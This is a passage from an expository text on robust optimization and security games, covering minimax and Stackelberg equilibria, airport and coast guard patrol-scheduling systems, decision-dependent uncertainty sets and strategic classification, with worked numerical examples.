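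The minimax theorem gives conditions under which the two values are equal. In a common version, each side's set of choices is closed, bounded and convex (it contains every weighted average of any two choices), and L is continuous, convex in x and concave in y. Mixed strategies over finite lists of actions satisfy these conditions because the expected loss is linear in each side's probabilities. In the warehouse example, if the company posts its guard at the warehouse five days in seven and the arsonist goes there two days in seven, neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

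The Nash equilibrium also includes the attacker's odds, which the robust calculation doesn't supply. The robust defender needs only her own odds, five days in seven. Against those odds, the arsonist expects to do the same damage at either site, so a Stackelberg follower could go to the office every time. In a Nash equilibrium he has to mix in the right proportions, because otherwise the defender would want to change her odds.

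Sometimes only the attacker has to randomize. Suppose a guard stands in a corridor one unit long, an intruder enters anywhere along it, and the loss is the square of the distance between them. The robust position is the middle, where the worst loss is 1/4, from an intruder at either end. If the guard could see where the intruder enters before choosing a position, the loss would be 0. No pair of fixed positions is a Nash equilibrium, because the loss is convex in the intruder's position and the theorem applies only if it is concave. But if the intruder chooses either end with equal probability, the guard's best position is still the middle, and the expected loss is 1/4. The fixed robust solution is then part of a Nash equilibrium. The guard has no reason to randomize because the loss is convex in his position.

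The gap between min max and max min can also cause errors in computation. Athanasopoulos and colleagues divide the attacker's possible choices into groups. They note that a defender can't find the best safe region for each group separately and take the lowest resulting margin, because the defender has to pick one region for all the groups and each group might have a different best one. The separate calculations can therefore make the system look safer than it is.

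### Writing one problem as the other

A defender can get the robust solution from a game without assuming that the follower is hostile. Goerigk and colleagues give the follower the same payoff for every action in U, so every action is a best response. A pessimistic leader prepares for the most damaging one, and so solves the robust problem. U no longer has to be closed or bounded, because the maximum of a constant payoff always exists.

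Som and colleagues use the same construction and also consider the optimistic leader, who counts on the best outcome in U. In the guard's case, she assumes that nobody will break in, so she considers both posts equally good. The robust defender's worst case can therefore come from an opponent who wants to do harm or from an indifferent one whose ties break against her, and both assumptions lead to the same decision.

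Translation in the other direction has to deal with an attacker who has aims of his own. Goerigk and colleagues show that this is possible for the optimistic version of the leader's problem. In the notation used here, their robust problem is:

min over x and y of L(x, y), subject to v(x, y) ≥ v(x, y′) for every y′ in U

The defender chooses x and names the action y that she expects from the attacker. The constraint requires that the attacker would not prefer any other action y′ in U. The attacker's aim is therefore a constraint in this formula, whereas in the leader's problem it is a separate optimization problem.

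In the thief's case, the guard has two posts and the thief has three actions, which makes six pairs. With the guard at the warehouse, only entering the office passes the test, because it is worth 3 to the thief and the alternatives are worth −5 and 0. With the guard at the office, only staying at home passes, because it is worth 0 and the alternatives are worth −1 and −5. The two remaining pairs give the defender losses of 4 and 0, so the defender puts the guard at the office, as the leader did.

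The set U contains the thief's three possible actions in both cases and doesn't change with the post. Goerigk and colleagues note that the set stays fixed whenever the defender's decision doesn't affect which actions are open to the attacker. So a model with a fixed uncertainty set can describe an attacker who wants something other than the greatest damage and who adapts to the defense. The two approaches differ mainly in where they state the attacker's aim, and less in what they can express.

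However, the translated problem lacks the usual protection of a robust solution. An ordinary robust constraint limits the loss for every y in U. In the translated problem, "for every y′ in U" applies to the attacker's preferences, and the constraints limit the loss only for the action he is predicted to take. A defender who uses this form therefore needs to know v just as well as one who writes the problem as a game.

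A pessimistic leader's problem is harder to write as a robust one because she has to prepare for every best response, and the set of best responses usually changes with x even if the set of possible actions doesn't. For example, the thief who values the unguarded warehouse at 0 has two best responses when the guard is at the office, robbing the warehouse and staying at home, but only one when the guard is at the warehouse, which is robbing the office. The robust version therefore needs a decision-dependent set. To describe that set, the defender must know the attacker's best attainable payoff for each x, and many problems have no compact formula for this payoff. Linear problems and some convex ones are exceptions.

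Because of this difficulty, Goerigk and colleagues consider leader-follower problems the more general class. They could rewrite most of the robust problems they studied as leader-follower problems without needing such a formula. They suspect that the reverse is impossible in general but haven't proved it.

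## Security games: committing to a random defense

In a security game, a defender spreads limited protection over several targets and an attacker chooses which to hit. Like the thief, the attacker has aims of his own. These games are simple enough in structure that a computer can often find the best commitment quickly. In the United States, airport police, air marshals and the coast guard have used such calculations to plan patrols.

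### Four payoffs for each target

In the model from *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011), a defender assigns resources, such as guards or patrol cars, to targets, usually at random. The coverage probability cᵢ is the probability that at least one resource is at target i. If a guard covers targets 1 and 2 on half of all days and targets 2 and 3 on the rest, the coverage probabilities are 1/2, 1 and 1/2.

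Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if the target is covered and one for each side if it is open. If the attacker hits target i, the expected payoffs are:

defender: cᵢ · Dᵢ(covered) + (1 − cᵢ) · Dᵢ(open)

attacker: cᵢ · Aᵢ(covered) + (1 − cᵢ) · Aᵢ(open)

The defender's payoff is −L, where L is her loss, and the attacker's payoff is v. The model assumes that covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker whenever he strikes there, but it assumes no other connection between their payoffs. For instance, the attacker may care about publicity or the cost of mounting the attack, while the defender cares about neither.

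Some resources cover several targets together. An air marshal who flies out on one flight has to come back on another, so the marshal covers both flights or neither. Korzhyk and colleagues call such a set of targets a schedule. A checkpoint on an airport road covers a schedule of only one target.

The usual solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the attacker observes the coverage probabilities and breaks ties in the defender's favor. The defender can usually break a tie this way herself by shifting a little coverage, as with the indifferent thief.

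The attacker only has to know the coverage probabilities to respond. If he can't observe them, he has to work out what the defender will do, which requires knowing her payoffs too. Korzhyk and colleagues think assuming he knows them is much harder to justify in practice, and suggest this as a possible reason why the deployed systems use the Stackelberg model.

### Computing the best commitment

In Conitzer's game of up and down, trial and error is enough to find the leader's best commitment. It is an even mix, which gives her 2.5 instead of the 1 she gets without commitment. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) describes a general method for larger games, which Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006.

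The method takes the follower's actions one at a time. For each action y, it finds the leader's best mix among those to which y is a best response. If pₓ is the probability of the leader's action x, the problem is:

maximize the sum over x of pₓ · (leader's payoff from x and y)

subject to: the sum over x of pₓ · v(x, y) ≥ the sum over x of pₓ · v(x, y′), for every other action y′

The constraint is the same as in the robust version of the leader's problem, where the leader named the action she expected. The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. The goal and the constraints are all weighted sums of the probabilities, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. After solving one program for each action, the leader takes the mix with the highest payoff.

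Solving Conitzer's game takes two programs, one for each follower action. If the leader plays up with probability p, the follower gets p from going left and 1 − p from going right. Left is a best response when p is at least 1/2, and the leader then gets p, which is at most 1. Right is a best response when p is at most 1/2, and the leader then gets 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which is at most 2.5. She therefore commits to playing up with probability 1/2.

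Conitzer and Korzhyk also merged all the programs into one. On random games with 50 actions per player, the merged program was usually much faster, except in zero-sum games. In preliminary tests, it seemed less practical for larger games, possibly because it takes more memory.

The defender in a security game can have so many possible actions that her best strategy is hard to compute. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to place ten guards at 100 targets. But if each guard can cover any single target, the defender can work directly with the probability that each target is covered, because she can achieve any set of probabilities that add up to no more than ten with some random assignment of guards. She then solves 100 linear programs, one for each target the attacker might hit, with 100 variables each. The problem is harder if guards cover schedules of several targets or if there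 are several possible types of attacker.

### Three targets and one guard

Korzhyk and colleagues use a small game to show how much the robust plan and the Stackelberg plan can differ. One guard can cover one of three targets. The attacker gets 1 if he hits an open target and 0 if he hits a covered one, so he values all the targets equally. The defender gets 0 if he hits an open target. If he hits a covered one, she gets 1 at target 1, 2 at target 2 and 3 at target 3.

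The robust defender wants the highest expected payoff she can guarantee, whichever target the attacker hits. If she expected less from an attack on one target than on the others, she could raise her worst case by moving some coverage to that target. So she sets c₁ = 2c₂ = 3c₃, which gives coverage of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and an expected payoff of 6/11.

The Stackelberg defender knows that the attacker will hit the target with the least coverage, and she would like it to be target 3. Target 3 can have the least coverage only if its coverage is at most 1/3, so her payoff there is at most 3 · 1/3 = 1. Likewise, her payoff is at most 2/3 at target 2 and 1/3 at target 1. Her best plan is therefore to cover each target a third of the time and count on the attacker to break the tie by choosing target 3.

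| Defender's expected payoff | Attacker hits target 1 | Attacker hits target 2 | Attacker hits target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust plan (6/11, 3/11, 2/11) | 6/11 | 6/11 | 6/11 |
| Stackelberg plan (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

If the attacker hits target 1 with probability q and target 3 otherwise, the Stackelberg plan has an expected payoff of 1 − 2q/3 with these payoffs. The robust plan does better only if q is above 15/22, or about 68 percent.

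The defender can break the tie herself. If she covers the first two targets 34 percent of the time each and the third 32 percent, the attacker strictly prefers target 3 and she expects 0.96. But this depends on knowing his payoffs accurately. If an uncovered target 1 is really worth 1.05 to him, he attacks it instead and she expects only 0.34, which is worse than the robust plan's 6/11 (about 0.55). Coverage of 34.5, 34.5 and 31 percent would allow for an error of this size and still give her an expected 0.93. In this game, she can protect herself against a small mistake about the attacker while giving up much less than she would under the robust plan.

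### When the attacker may not be watching

The Stackelberg plan assumes that the attacker observes the coverage probabilities. But he may not try to, or he may be unable to spot the guards because they are in plain clothes. Korzhyk and colleagues asked whether the defender would need a different plan in those cases.

They first proved that a defender's strategy is part of some Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a minimax strategy, meaning that it minimizes the attacker's best available payoff. The robust plan maximizes the defender's own worst payoff. These goals are equivalent in a zero-sum game but not in the three-target game, where equal coverage holds the attacker to 2/3 while the robust plan lets him get 9/11 at target 3.

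The proof turns the security game into a zero-sum one. When the defender compares two coverage plans, all that matters at each target is the probability of an attack there multiplied by her gain from covering it. The proof replaces her payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's, so her gain from covering a target becomes equal to his loss. It then changes each target's attack probability in inverse proportion to the change in her gain there, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so she ranks her plans exactly as before. The attacker's payoffs haven't changed and he still attacks the same targets, so his strategy is still a best response. The defender's equilibrium strategies are therefore the same in both games, and in a zero-sum game they are the ones that minimize the attacker's best payoff.

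It also follows that the defender can't pick the wrong equilibrium strategy, because any of her equilibrium strategies forms a Nash equilibrium with any of the attacker's.

Their second result is that every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy if a resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. Suppose that a Stackelberg plan gives the attacker more than the minimax payoff. Starting from a minimax plan, the defender can remove coverage from his favorite targets until each is worth just over the minimax payoff to him. They remain his favorites, but each has more coverage than in the Stackelberg plan. She therefore does better whichever one he hits, so the Stackelberg plan was not the best. The proof needs the condition on subsets because she has to be able to remove coverage from one target without uncovering others.

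This result applies to the defender's plan but not to her payoff. In the three-target game, equal coverage is best whether or not the attacker watches. In the Nash equilibrium, however, the attacker hits the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, because only those probabilities leave her no reason to move the guard. Her expected payoff, calculated from the game's payoffs, is then 6/11 instead of 1, and 6/11 is no more than the robust plan guarantees.

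If each resource can cover any single target, the defender has only one such plan, except in the unusual case where some target is worth exactly the minimax payoff to the attacker even when covered. The checkpoints and patrols at Los Angeles airport are resources of this kind. A defender there who doesn't know whether attackers are watching can still use the Stackelberg plan, provided that an attacker who isn't watching plays an equilibrium strategy.

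### Flights in pairs

Air marshals don't meet the condition on subsets, because they have to fly complete tours. In principle, a marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg. But Korzhyk and colleagues point out that this would work only if an attacker believed the marshal would sit still during a hijacking.

They give an example with four targets and one guard, who covers either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together.

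| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Targets 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff, covered / open | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 |
| Attacker's payoff, covered / open | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |

The attacker never wants to hit target 3 or 4, and the defender would much rather he hit target 1 than target 2. If she covers targets 1 and 2 with probability p, target 1 is worth 5 − 3p to him and target 2 is worth 4 − p, so he is willing to hit target 1 if p is at most 1/2. If he can see her plan, she therefore sends the guard to targets 1 and 2 half the time and to targets 3 and 4 the other half. He hits target 1, and she gets 9.5.

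If the attacker can't see the defender's plan, she gains nothing by leaving the first pair open, because that no longer influences his choice. Her only Nash equilibrium strategy is to cover the first pair all the time. He then hits target 2 and she gets −2.

If the guard could also cover target 2 alone, the conflict would disappear. The defender would always cover target 2 and would also cover target 1 two-thirds of the time. Both targets would then be worth 3 to the attacker, and the defender's strategy would be both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy.

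Korzhyk and colleagues also generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings, to see how often the two models conflict. When the attacker hit one target and schedules contained two or three, the Stackelberg plan failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 percent of games. The share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew, which is encouraging for air marshals, who have many possible tours. But real payoffs are unlikely to resemble numbers drawn at random between −10 and 10, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a real security force would face the problem.

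### Two attacks at once

The Stackelberg and Nash plans agree much less reliably if the attacker can hit several targets at once, even when each guard covers a single target. In the same random tests, the two often conflicted when the attacker could make two or three attacks.

One of the examples has a guard, three targets and an attacker who hits two of them. Target 1 is a sensitive site where guarding barely reduces the damage. The defender loses 10 from an attack there if the site is covered and 11 if it is open. From an attack on either of the other targets, she loses nothing if it is covered and 3 if it is open. The attacker gets 1 at target 1 if it is covered and 3 if it is open. At each of the others, he gets nothing if it is covered and 2 if it is open.

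If the attacker sees the plan, the defender uses the guard mainly to keep him away from target 1. She covers it two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-sixth, which makes all three equally attractive to him. If he breaks ties in her favor, he attacks targets 2 and 3, and she expects to lose 5.

If the attacker doesn't see the plan, covering target 1 can't keep him away and reduces the loss by only 1 when he attacks it. The guard is more useful at targets 2 and 3, so in the only Nash equilibrium the guard splits the time equally between them. The attacker always hits target 1 and picks one of the others at random, and the defender expects to lose 12.5. A defender in this position needs to know whether attackers can observe her plan, because the two plans put the guard in different places.

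### Patrols at airports and ports

The police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR since August 2007. It schedules vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and patrols by bomb-sniffing dogs in its eight terminals. Using payoffs estimated by police experts, the program finds a strong Stackelberg equilibrium against several possible types of attacker, then draws a schedule at random from the resulting plan.

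ARMOR's developers reviewed the evidence for it in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010). Before ARMOR, the police set up one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and rotated through the roads in a fixed order. Anyone who watched for long enough could predict the next location. Replacing that schedule with an unpredictable one is easy to justify without data, but it is harder to show that the equilibrium calculation adds something beyond randomness.

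Some of the evidence comes from ARMOR's own model, in which three dog teams following its plan gave the police a higher expected payoff than six teams scheduled with equal probability everywhere. When Taylor and colleagues quadrupled the police's loss from a successful attack, the plan stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. But they acknowledge that other changes to the payoffs could alter the plan by any amount. These comparisons all assume that attackers have the payoffs the experts assigned them and respond optimally, so they can't show whether real attackers do.

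Laboratory experiments tested the assumptions about behavior. Volunteers played a game in which they tried to steal treasure from pirates, and earned money based on their performance. Some saw the pirates' plan for guarding the treasure, while others saw little or none of it. Plans computed with ARMOR's method did better than guarding every target with equal probability in every condition. This is better evidence than the model alone, but the volunteers weren't terrorists, and the equal-probability plan was easy to beat because it ignored the value of the targets.

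The evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, seven stops at the checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues took this as a sign that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers at a high rate. The figures can't support that conclusion, because nobody knows how many weapons got through. There is also no comparable count from before ARMOR, and a larger security budget had paid for more checkpoints since then. Senior police officers said the airport had become safer, and outside experts praised the system, but arrest statistics that might have allowed a proper comparison were too sensitive to release.

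Taylor and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no estimate of the system's cost and no good measure of deterrence, which may be its main benefit. An attacker who gives up leaves no record, and one who goes to another airport counts as a success for Los Angeles. Turning the system on and off on different days would give a clearer answer, but would be impractical and possibly unethical. They still concluded that there was strong evidence for ARMOR over hand-made or uniformly random schedules, which overstates what the evidence can show about preventing attacks.

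The Federal Air Marshals Service began a pilot of a second program, IRIS, in October 2009. IRIS chooses which flights get marshals, with thousands of staff and tens of thousands of flights to consider. According to Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009), in *Security Applications*, describing a game of this size may take hundreds of thousands of numbers, so the developers built a method that lets experts supply fewer. The pilot followed an extensive internal review, which shows that the service was satisfied but gives outsiders no results to check.

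The U.S. Coast Guard uses a similar program, PROTECT, to randomize the times of harbor patrols, the order in which boats visit places, and what crews do there. Its designers also dropped the assumption that attackers always choose their best target, as *PROTECT* explains. After an operational test in Boston, the Coast Guard reported that the old patterns in its patrols had disappeared and that boats visited the most valuable sites more often. The agency judged the deployment a success, according to *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*. But the program was designed to produce these changes in the patrols, and they don't show that it prevented an attack.

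Route Fifty reported in *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016) that PROTECT was in use in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston, and that ARMOR had moved to a private company run by former students of Milind Tambe, one of its creators. Continued use suggests that the schedules were practical and that the agencies trusted them. But attacks on these targets are so rare that even years without one would be weak evidence that the patrols deterred anyone.

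## Uncertainty sets that depend on the defender's decision

In a security game, a guard at a terminal doesn't make an attack there impossible, but changes what the attack is worth to each side. Other measures change what an attacker can do. If a company bricks up a back door, nobody can come in that way, and if it opens a second office, burglars have one more place to try. A decision-dependent uncertainty set U(x) represents such changes by giving each decision x its own set of possible outcomes. The robust problem becomes:

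min over x of max over y in U(x) of L(x, y)

Lefebvre, Schmidt and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems*, describe the two forms of U(x) that researchers use most. Both measure harm with numbers u₁ to uₙ, one for each item that can go wrong, where 0 means no harm and 1 means the most harm possible. The budgeted set is:

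u₁ + … + uₙ ≤ Γ, and 0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ 1 − γᵢxᵢ for each item i

As in Bertsimas and Sim's method, the budget Γ limits how much can go wrong in total. The defender sets xᵢ to 1 to protect item i, usually at a cost, and this removes a fraction γᵢ of the item's exposure.

The knapsack set is:

f₁u₁ + … + fₙuₙ ≤ b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and 0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ 1 for each item i

The defender uses item i when xᵢ = 1, and each item in use adds wᵢ to the budget for harm. Full harm to item i uses up fᵢ of this budget. The defender can't protect single items, but she can keep the budget small by using few of them. If a delivery firm plans for three delayed roads whatever route it takes, a three-road route must withstand delays on all its roads, but a thirty-road route on only a tenth of them. With a budget that grows with the number of roads, the two routes must withstand delays on more similar shares of their roads.

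### Hardening one of three assets

A fictitious company has three assets, and an attacker can divide his effort among them. Putting all his effort into asset 1, 2 or 3 costs the company 10, 6 or 5, respectively. With a budget of 1, his shares of effort u₁, u₂ and u₃ add up to at most 1, and the company loses 10u₁ + 6u₂ + 5u₃. If the company does nothing, the worst attack puts everything into asset 1 and costs 10.

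The company can harden asset 1, which removes 80 percent of its exposure. The benefit depends on what the company assumes about the next attack.

| Assumption | Worst attack after hardening | Loss | Loss plus a hardening cost of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old attack repeats | All effort on asset 1 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Fixed set, with less damage at asset 1 | All effort on asset 2 | 6 | 9.5 |
| Decision-dependent set | 0.2 on asset 1, 0.8 on asset 2 | 6.8 | 10.3 |

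The company should pay up to 8 to harden asset 1 under the first assumption, 4 under the second and 3.2 under the third. At a price of 3.5, it should harden the asset under the first two assumptions but not the third, where the price plus the remaining loss would be 10.3, more than the 10 it would lose without hardening.

The first row leaves out displacement, in which attacks move from a protected target to another one. An AI developer makes the same mistake by blocking one kind of jailbreak and then testing the system only with the old attacks.

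The other two rows allow for displacement, but they describe different kinds of hardening. Suppose asset 1 is a room with ten machines, and the attacker needs a tenth of his effort to wreck each one. If the company armors all ten so that the same effort does a fifth of the damage, he does better to spend all his effort on asset 2, and the loss is 6. If it moves eight machines into a vault he can't open, he wrecks the other two with a fifth of his effort and spends the rest on asset 2, so the loss is 2 + 4.8 = 6.8. A company that uses the wrong row could misjudge the value of hardening even though it expects the attacker to react.

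Protection can also change the rest of the plan. *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) gives the example of a traveler looking for the shortest route through a small network. Any road may be up to 50 percent longer than expected, and the uncertainty budget allows one full delay or several partial ones. The nominally shortest route has a length of 95, or 127 in the worst case. The ordinary robust route uses five shorter roads and has a nominal length of 97.4, or 110.15 in the worst case.

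Suppose she can protect one road, which cuts its largest possible delay by 80 percent. The best plan is to take a third route, with roads of 15.3, 16 and 64, and protect the longest. Its worst case is 108.1, which occurs when the protected road has a small delay and the remaining budget falls on the road of 16. Without protection, this route's worst case would be 127.3, calculated from the paper's figures, so a traveler who chose her route first would not have picked it. Protecting the longest road on the ordinary robust route lowers that route's worst case only to 109.15.

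### Finding the best decision

If effort is divisible, the usual method is to replace the attacker's problem with its dual, a minimization problem with the same optimal value. For the budgeted set, with dᵢ as the loss from a full attack on item i, the dual is:

minimize Γπ + the sum over i of λᵢ(1 − γᵢxᵢ)

subject to: π + λᵢ ≥ dᵢ for every i, with π and all λᵢ at least 0

The number π is a price for each unit of attack effort, and λᵢ is an extra price for effort spent on item i. After the company hardens asset 1, the best prices are π = 6 and λ₁ = 4, with the other λᵢ at 0. They prove that no attack can cost more than 6.8, because for every attack in U(x):

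10u₁ + 6u₂ + 5u₃ ≤ 6(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) + 4u₁ ≤ 6 + 4 · 0.2 = 6.8

Since the attacker's maximum is now a minimum, the defender can choose x and the dual variables in a single minimization. With a fixed set, the resulting problem is often easy to solve. Here, the term λᵢ(1 − γᵢxᵢ) multiplies two unknowns, λᵢ and xᵢ, and such bilinear terms make the problem much harder.

If xᵢ can only be 0 or 1, the defender can replace the product with a new variable z and require that z ≤ λᵢ and z ≤ Mxᵢ, where M is a number that λᵢ never needs to exceed. When xᵢ is 0, z has to be 0, and when xᵢ is 1, z can be as large as λᵢ. The replacement is therefore exact, but the solving time depends on M, because solvers usually start with a relaxed problem in which xᵢ may be a fraction. In the example, with M = 10, the relaxed problem lets the company harden 40 percent of asset 1, pay 1.4 and receive the whole benefit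 of hardening, for a total of 8.2. The true minimum is 10, so the solver must do more work to rule out this impossible plan. With M = 4, the relaxed problem already gives 10.

When a yes-or-no decision lowers the upper limit on each harm, Nohadani and Sharma avoid the products by moving the decision from the set into the damage. In the example, asset 1 is split into two assets, a fifth that always stays exposed and four-fifths that hardening makes worthless to attack. The attacker's set of actions is then fixed, and the worst loss is still 6.8. A fixed set can therefore describe the vault correctly if the company separates the machines inside it from those outside.

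No such device is likely to work for every problem. Nohadani and Sharma prove that robust linear problems are NP-complete when linear inequalities define U(x) and x shifts the limits in those inequalities. No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and most researchers doubt that one exists. When the limits are fixed, these robust problems can be solved quickly.

Their proof uses a standard logic puzzle, in which a solver sets switches so that each of m conditions holds. Each condition names positions for three switches and holds if at least one of those switches is in its named position. In the robust version, the defender sets the switches and may leave some partway. For each condition, nature then chooses a number that is at most 1 and at least as large as the closest match between a switch and its named position. The defender wants the largest guaranteed total, so the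 worst case is that nature chooses the lowest number allowed for each condition. The defender can guarantee a total of m only if every condition has a switch fully in its named position, which means that the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for solving all such robust problems would therefore also solve all these puzzles fast.

Another way to compute a robust decision is to treat the problem as a leader-follower game, using the equivalence that Goerigk and colleagues proved. The follower sees x and picks the most damaging u in U(x). Lefebvre and colleagues compared this approach with the classic dual method on three tasks: finding a short route, packing the most valuable items within a weight limit, and choosing investments. They generated 100 problems for each task and type of set, and gave each method two hours per problem.

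With budgeted sets and divisible harm, the classic method solved 17 more route problems, 24 more investment problems and 5 more packing problems than the game version. The game version is larger because it includes the attacker's choices and constraints as well as the dual variables. A knapsack set adds only one such constraint besides the simple limits on each uᵢ, and the two methods' results were closer with those sets. Both methods solved every route problem, while the game version solved 10 more packing problems and 10 fewer investment problems than the classic method.

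The game version is more useful when each harm happens in full or not at all, as when an attacker can destroy a bridge but not a fifth of it. The dual method doesn't work there, because the dual may no longer have the same value as the attacker's problem. Lefebvre and colleagues used MibS, a solver for leader-follower problems, and compared it with Yasol, a more general solver that they ran on two versions of each problem. With budgeted sets, MibS solved 95 of the 100 route problems, while Yasol solved at most 32. On the packing problems, the figures were 36 and 25. But the route networks had at most 20 points, while the classic method solved route problems with up to 275 points when the sets were budgeted and harm was divisible. Even the 20-point problems needed more than 1,200 constraints for the attacker alone.

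The best decision in these tests also depended strongly on the cost of protection. In the route problems with divisible harm, the best plans protected almost every road on the route when protection cost 1 per road, and none when it cost 5.

### Sets of probability distributions

A defender may also be unsure how likely each attack is. Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, extend the approach to a set P(x) of probability distributions. The defender minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution in P(x). They consider five ways to define this set. Two limit averages and similar statistics, and three limit the distance from a reference distribution.

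One of these distances is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved when turning one distribution into the other. P(x) then contains every distribution within a radius r(x) of the reference. Suppose a company's records show 20 percent of attacks at a site where each costs 10 and 80 percent at a site where each costs 4, for an expected loss of 5.2. If the distance between the sites is 1 and the radius is 0.3, the worst case shifts 30 percent of all attacks to the costlier site, which raises the expected loss to 7. Better record-keeping that reduced the radius to 0.1 would lower the worst-case expected loss to 5.8.

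The better records would narrow what the company has to prepare for without stopping any attacks, whereas the vault reduced what an attacker could do. Both changes make the uncertainty set smaller, so a defender who adds up their benefits should count the two separately.

Luo and Mehrotra again use duality to remove the inner maximum, and products again remain, such as the radius r(x) times a dual variable. The resulting problems are generally non-convex, so a plan can be better than all similar plans and still be far from the best. Luo and Mehrotra leave these problems to general global optimization methods and don't test how fast those methods are.

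*On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) tests whether the extra work is worthwhile. It studies a shop whose prices affect demand and a company whose choice of locations affects how many customers it gets. For each problem, it compares an uncertainty set that changes with the decision to one that doesn't. The decision-dependent set improved results on new data by up to 11 percent on average for the shop and 7 percent for the company. For the shop, it also cut the gap between the promised and the actual result by up to 65 percent. The computations took 2 to 25 times as long for medium and large shop problems, and 2 to 12 times as long for the location problems. Customers don't try to harm the shop, so these gains are weak evidence of how much a defender would gain against attackers.

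### Deriving the set from an attacker's costs

The examples so far take the limits in U(x) as given. One way to derive them is to ask which actions are worth their cost to the attacker. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies this idea to people who alter their data to get a better decision from a classifier. The paper begins with the finding that pupils from homes with many books tend to do better at school. If a school selected pupils on this basis, parents would soon buy books only to improve their children's chances of admission.

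In their model, the school publishes its classifier first. An applicant with true data a then chooses what data b to present, at a cost c(a, b). Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance. He changes his data only if he can reach an accepted b for less than 2. The set of data he might present is therefore:

U(a) = all b with c(a, b) < 2

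Suppose the school wants to admit families that already own more than 50 books, and each added book costs a family 0.02. A family will buy up to 99 books, but not 100. If the school requires 150 books, a family with 51 buys 99 and gets in, while a family with 50 would need 100 and doesn't buy them. The school makes no mistakes, even though many families buy books just to get in. Deserving families bear the expense, since one with 60 books has to buy another 90.

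The school can also change the set through deterrence by hardening, which makes some changes not worth their cost. If inspecting homes raises the cost of each added book to 0.1, families will add at most 19, so the set now depends on the decision to inspect. A requirement of 70 books then separates the same two groups.

The applicant's aim matters as well as his costs. A robust school that used the same sets would assume that each family does whatever makes the classifier most wrong. If it considered a requirement of 150 books, it would expect deserving families with 51 to 149 to buy no more and be turned away, and it would count them all as errors. The model of Hardt and colleagues rules this out because those families want to get in.

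The school's problem is easy when the cost of a change is the price of the new data minus a value for the old data, or zero if that difference is negative. The best classifier is then a threshold on the price, and the school can find a nearly optimal threshold from a sample of applicants. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even coming close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even finding a locally optimal classifier is PLS-hard, so no fast general method is known for that either.

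Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They treated a change as costly if it would reduce the spammer's income, so removing a web address cost more than adding words. They then simulated spammers whose true costs differed from those used to build the classifier. Their method still beat a standard classifier not designed to handle gaming, even when there was little gaming. However, the simulated spammers always responded optimally to their costs, so the test covers errors in the cost estimates but not spammers who behave in some other way.

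*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeats this setup with a method that can use more general costs. Accuracy was 81 percent without gaming. With gaming, it fell to about 54 percent for a classifier that ignored gaming, but was about 80 percent for one that anticipated the true costs, once a parameter in the cost function was at least 0.2. The paper also criticizes the linear costs that Hardt and colleagues assumed when training, because they assign zero cost to many changes. An uncertainty set based on such costs is unbounded in those directions.

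### Attackers who want something in particular

The same idea applies to the thief in the earlier example, who wanted the office cash and would lose 1 by robbing the warehouse. Let U(x) contain only the actions that are at least as good for him as staying at home. If the guard is at the warehouse, the set contains robbing the office and staying at home, so the worst loss is 4. If the guard is at the office, the set contains only staying at home, so the company loses nothing. The robust company now puts its guard at the office, as the leader in the game did.

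But a set of worthwhile actions doesn't show which one the thief prefers. Suppose that an unguarded warehouse is worth 1 to him after all, and that the company also has a kiosk worth 2 to him. If the guard is at the office, he robs the kiosk, which costs the company 1. The robust company still guards the warehouse, because robbing it is worthwhile for him and would cost the company 10, and so it loses 4 at the office. A set limited to actions close to his best would leave the warehouse out, but the company would need to know more about his payoffs to define it.

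The hardening example has the same limitation. The figure of 6.8 assumes that the attacker moves to asset 2 because it is the most damaging target left. If he cares more about asset 3, the loss after hardening is 2 + 0.8 · 5 = 6. If he wants only what is in asset 1, he destroys the two machines outside the vault and stops, and the loss is 2. Against either of these attackers, hardening is worth paying 3.5 for. U(x) limits what they can do after hardening, but the company can't predict from it whether displacement will happen without knowing their aims.

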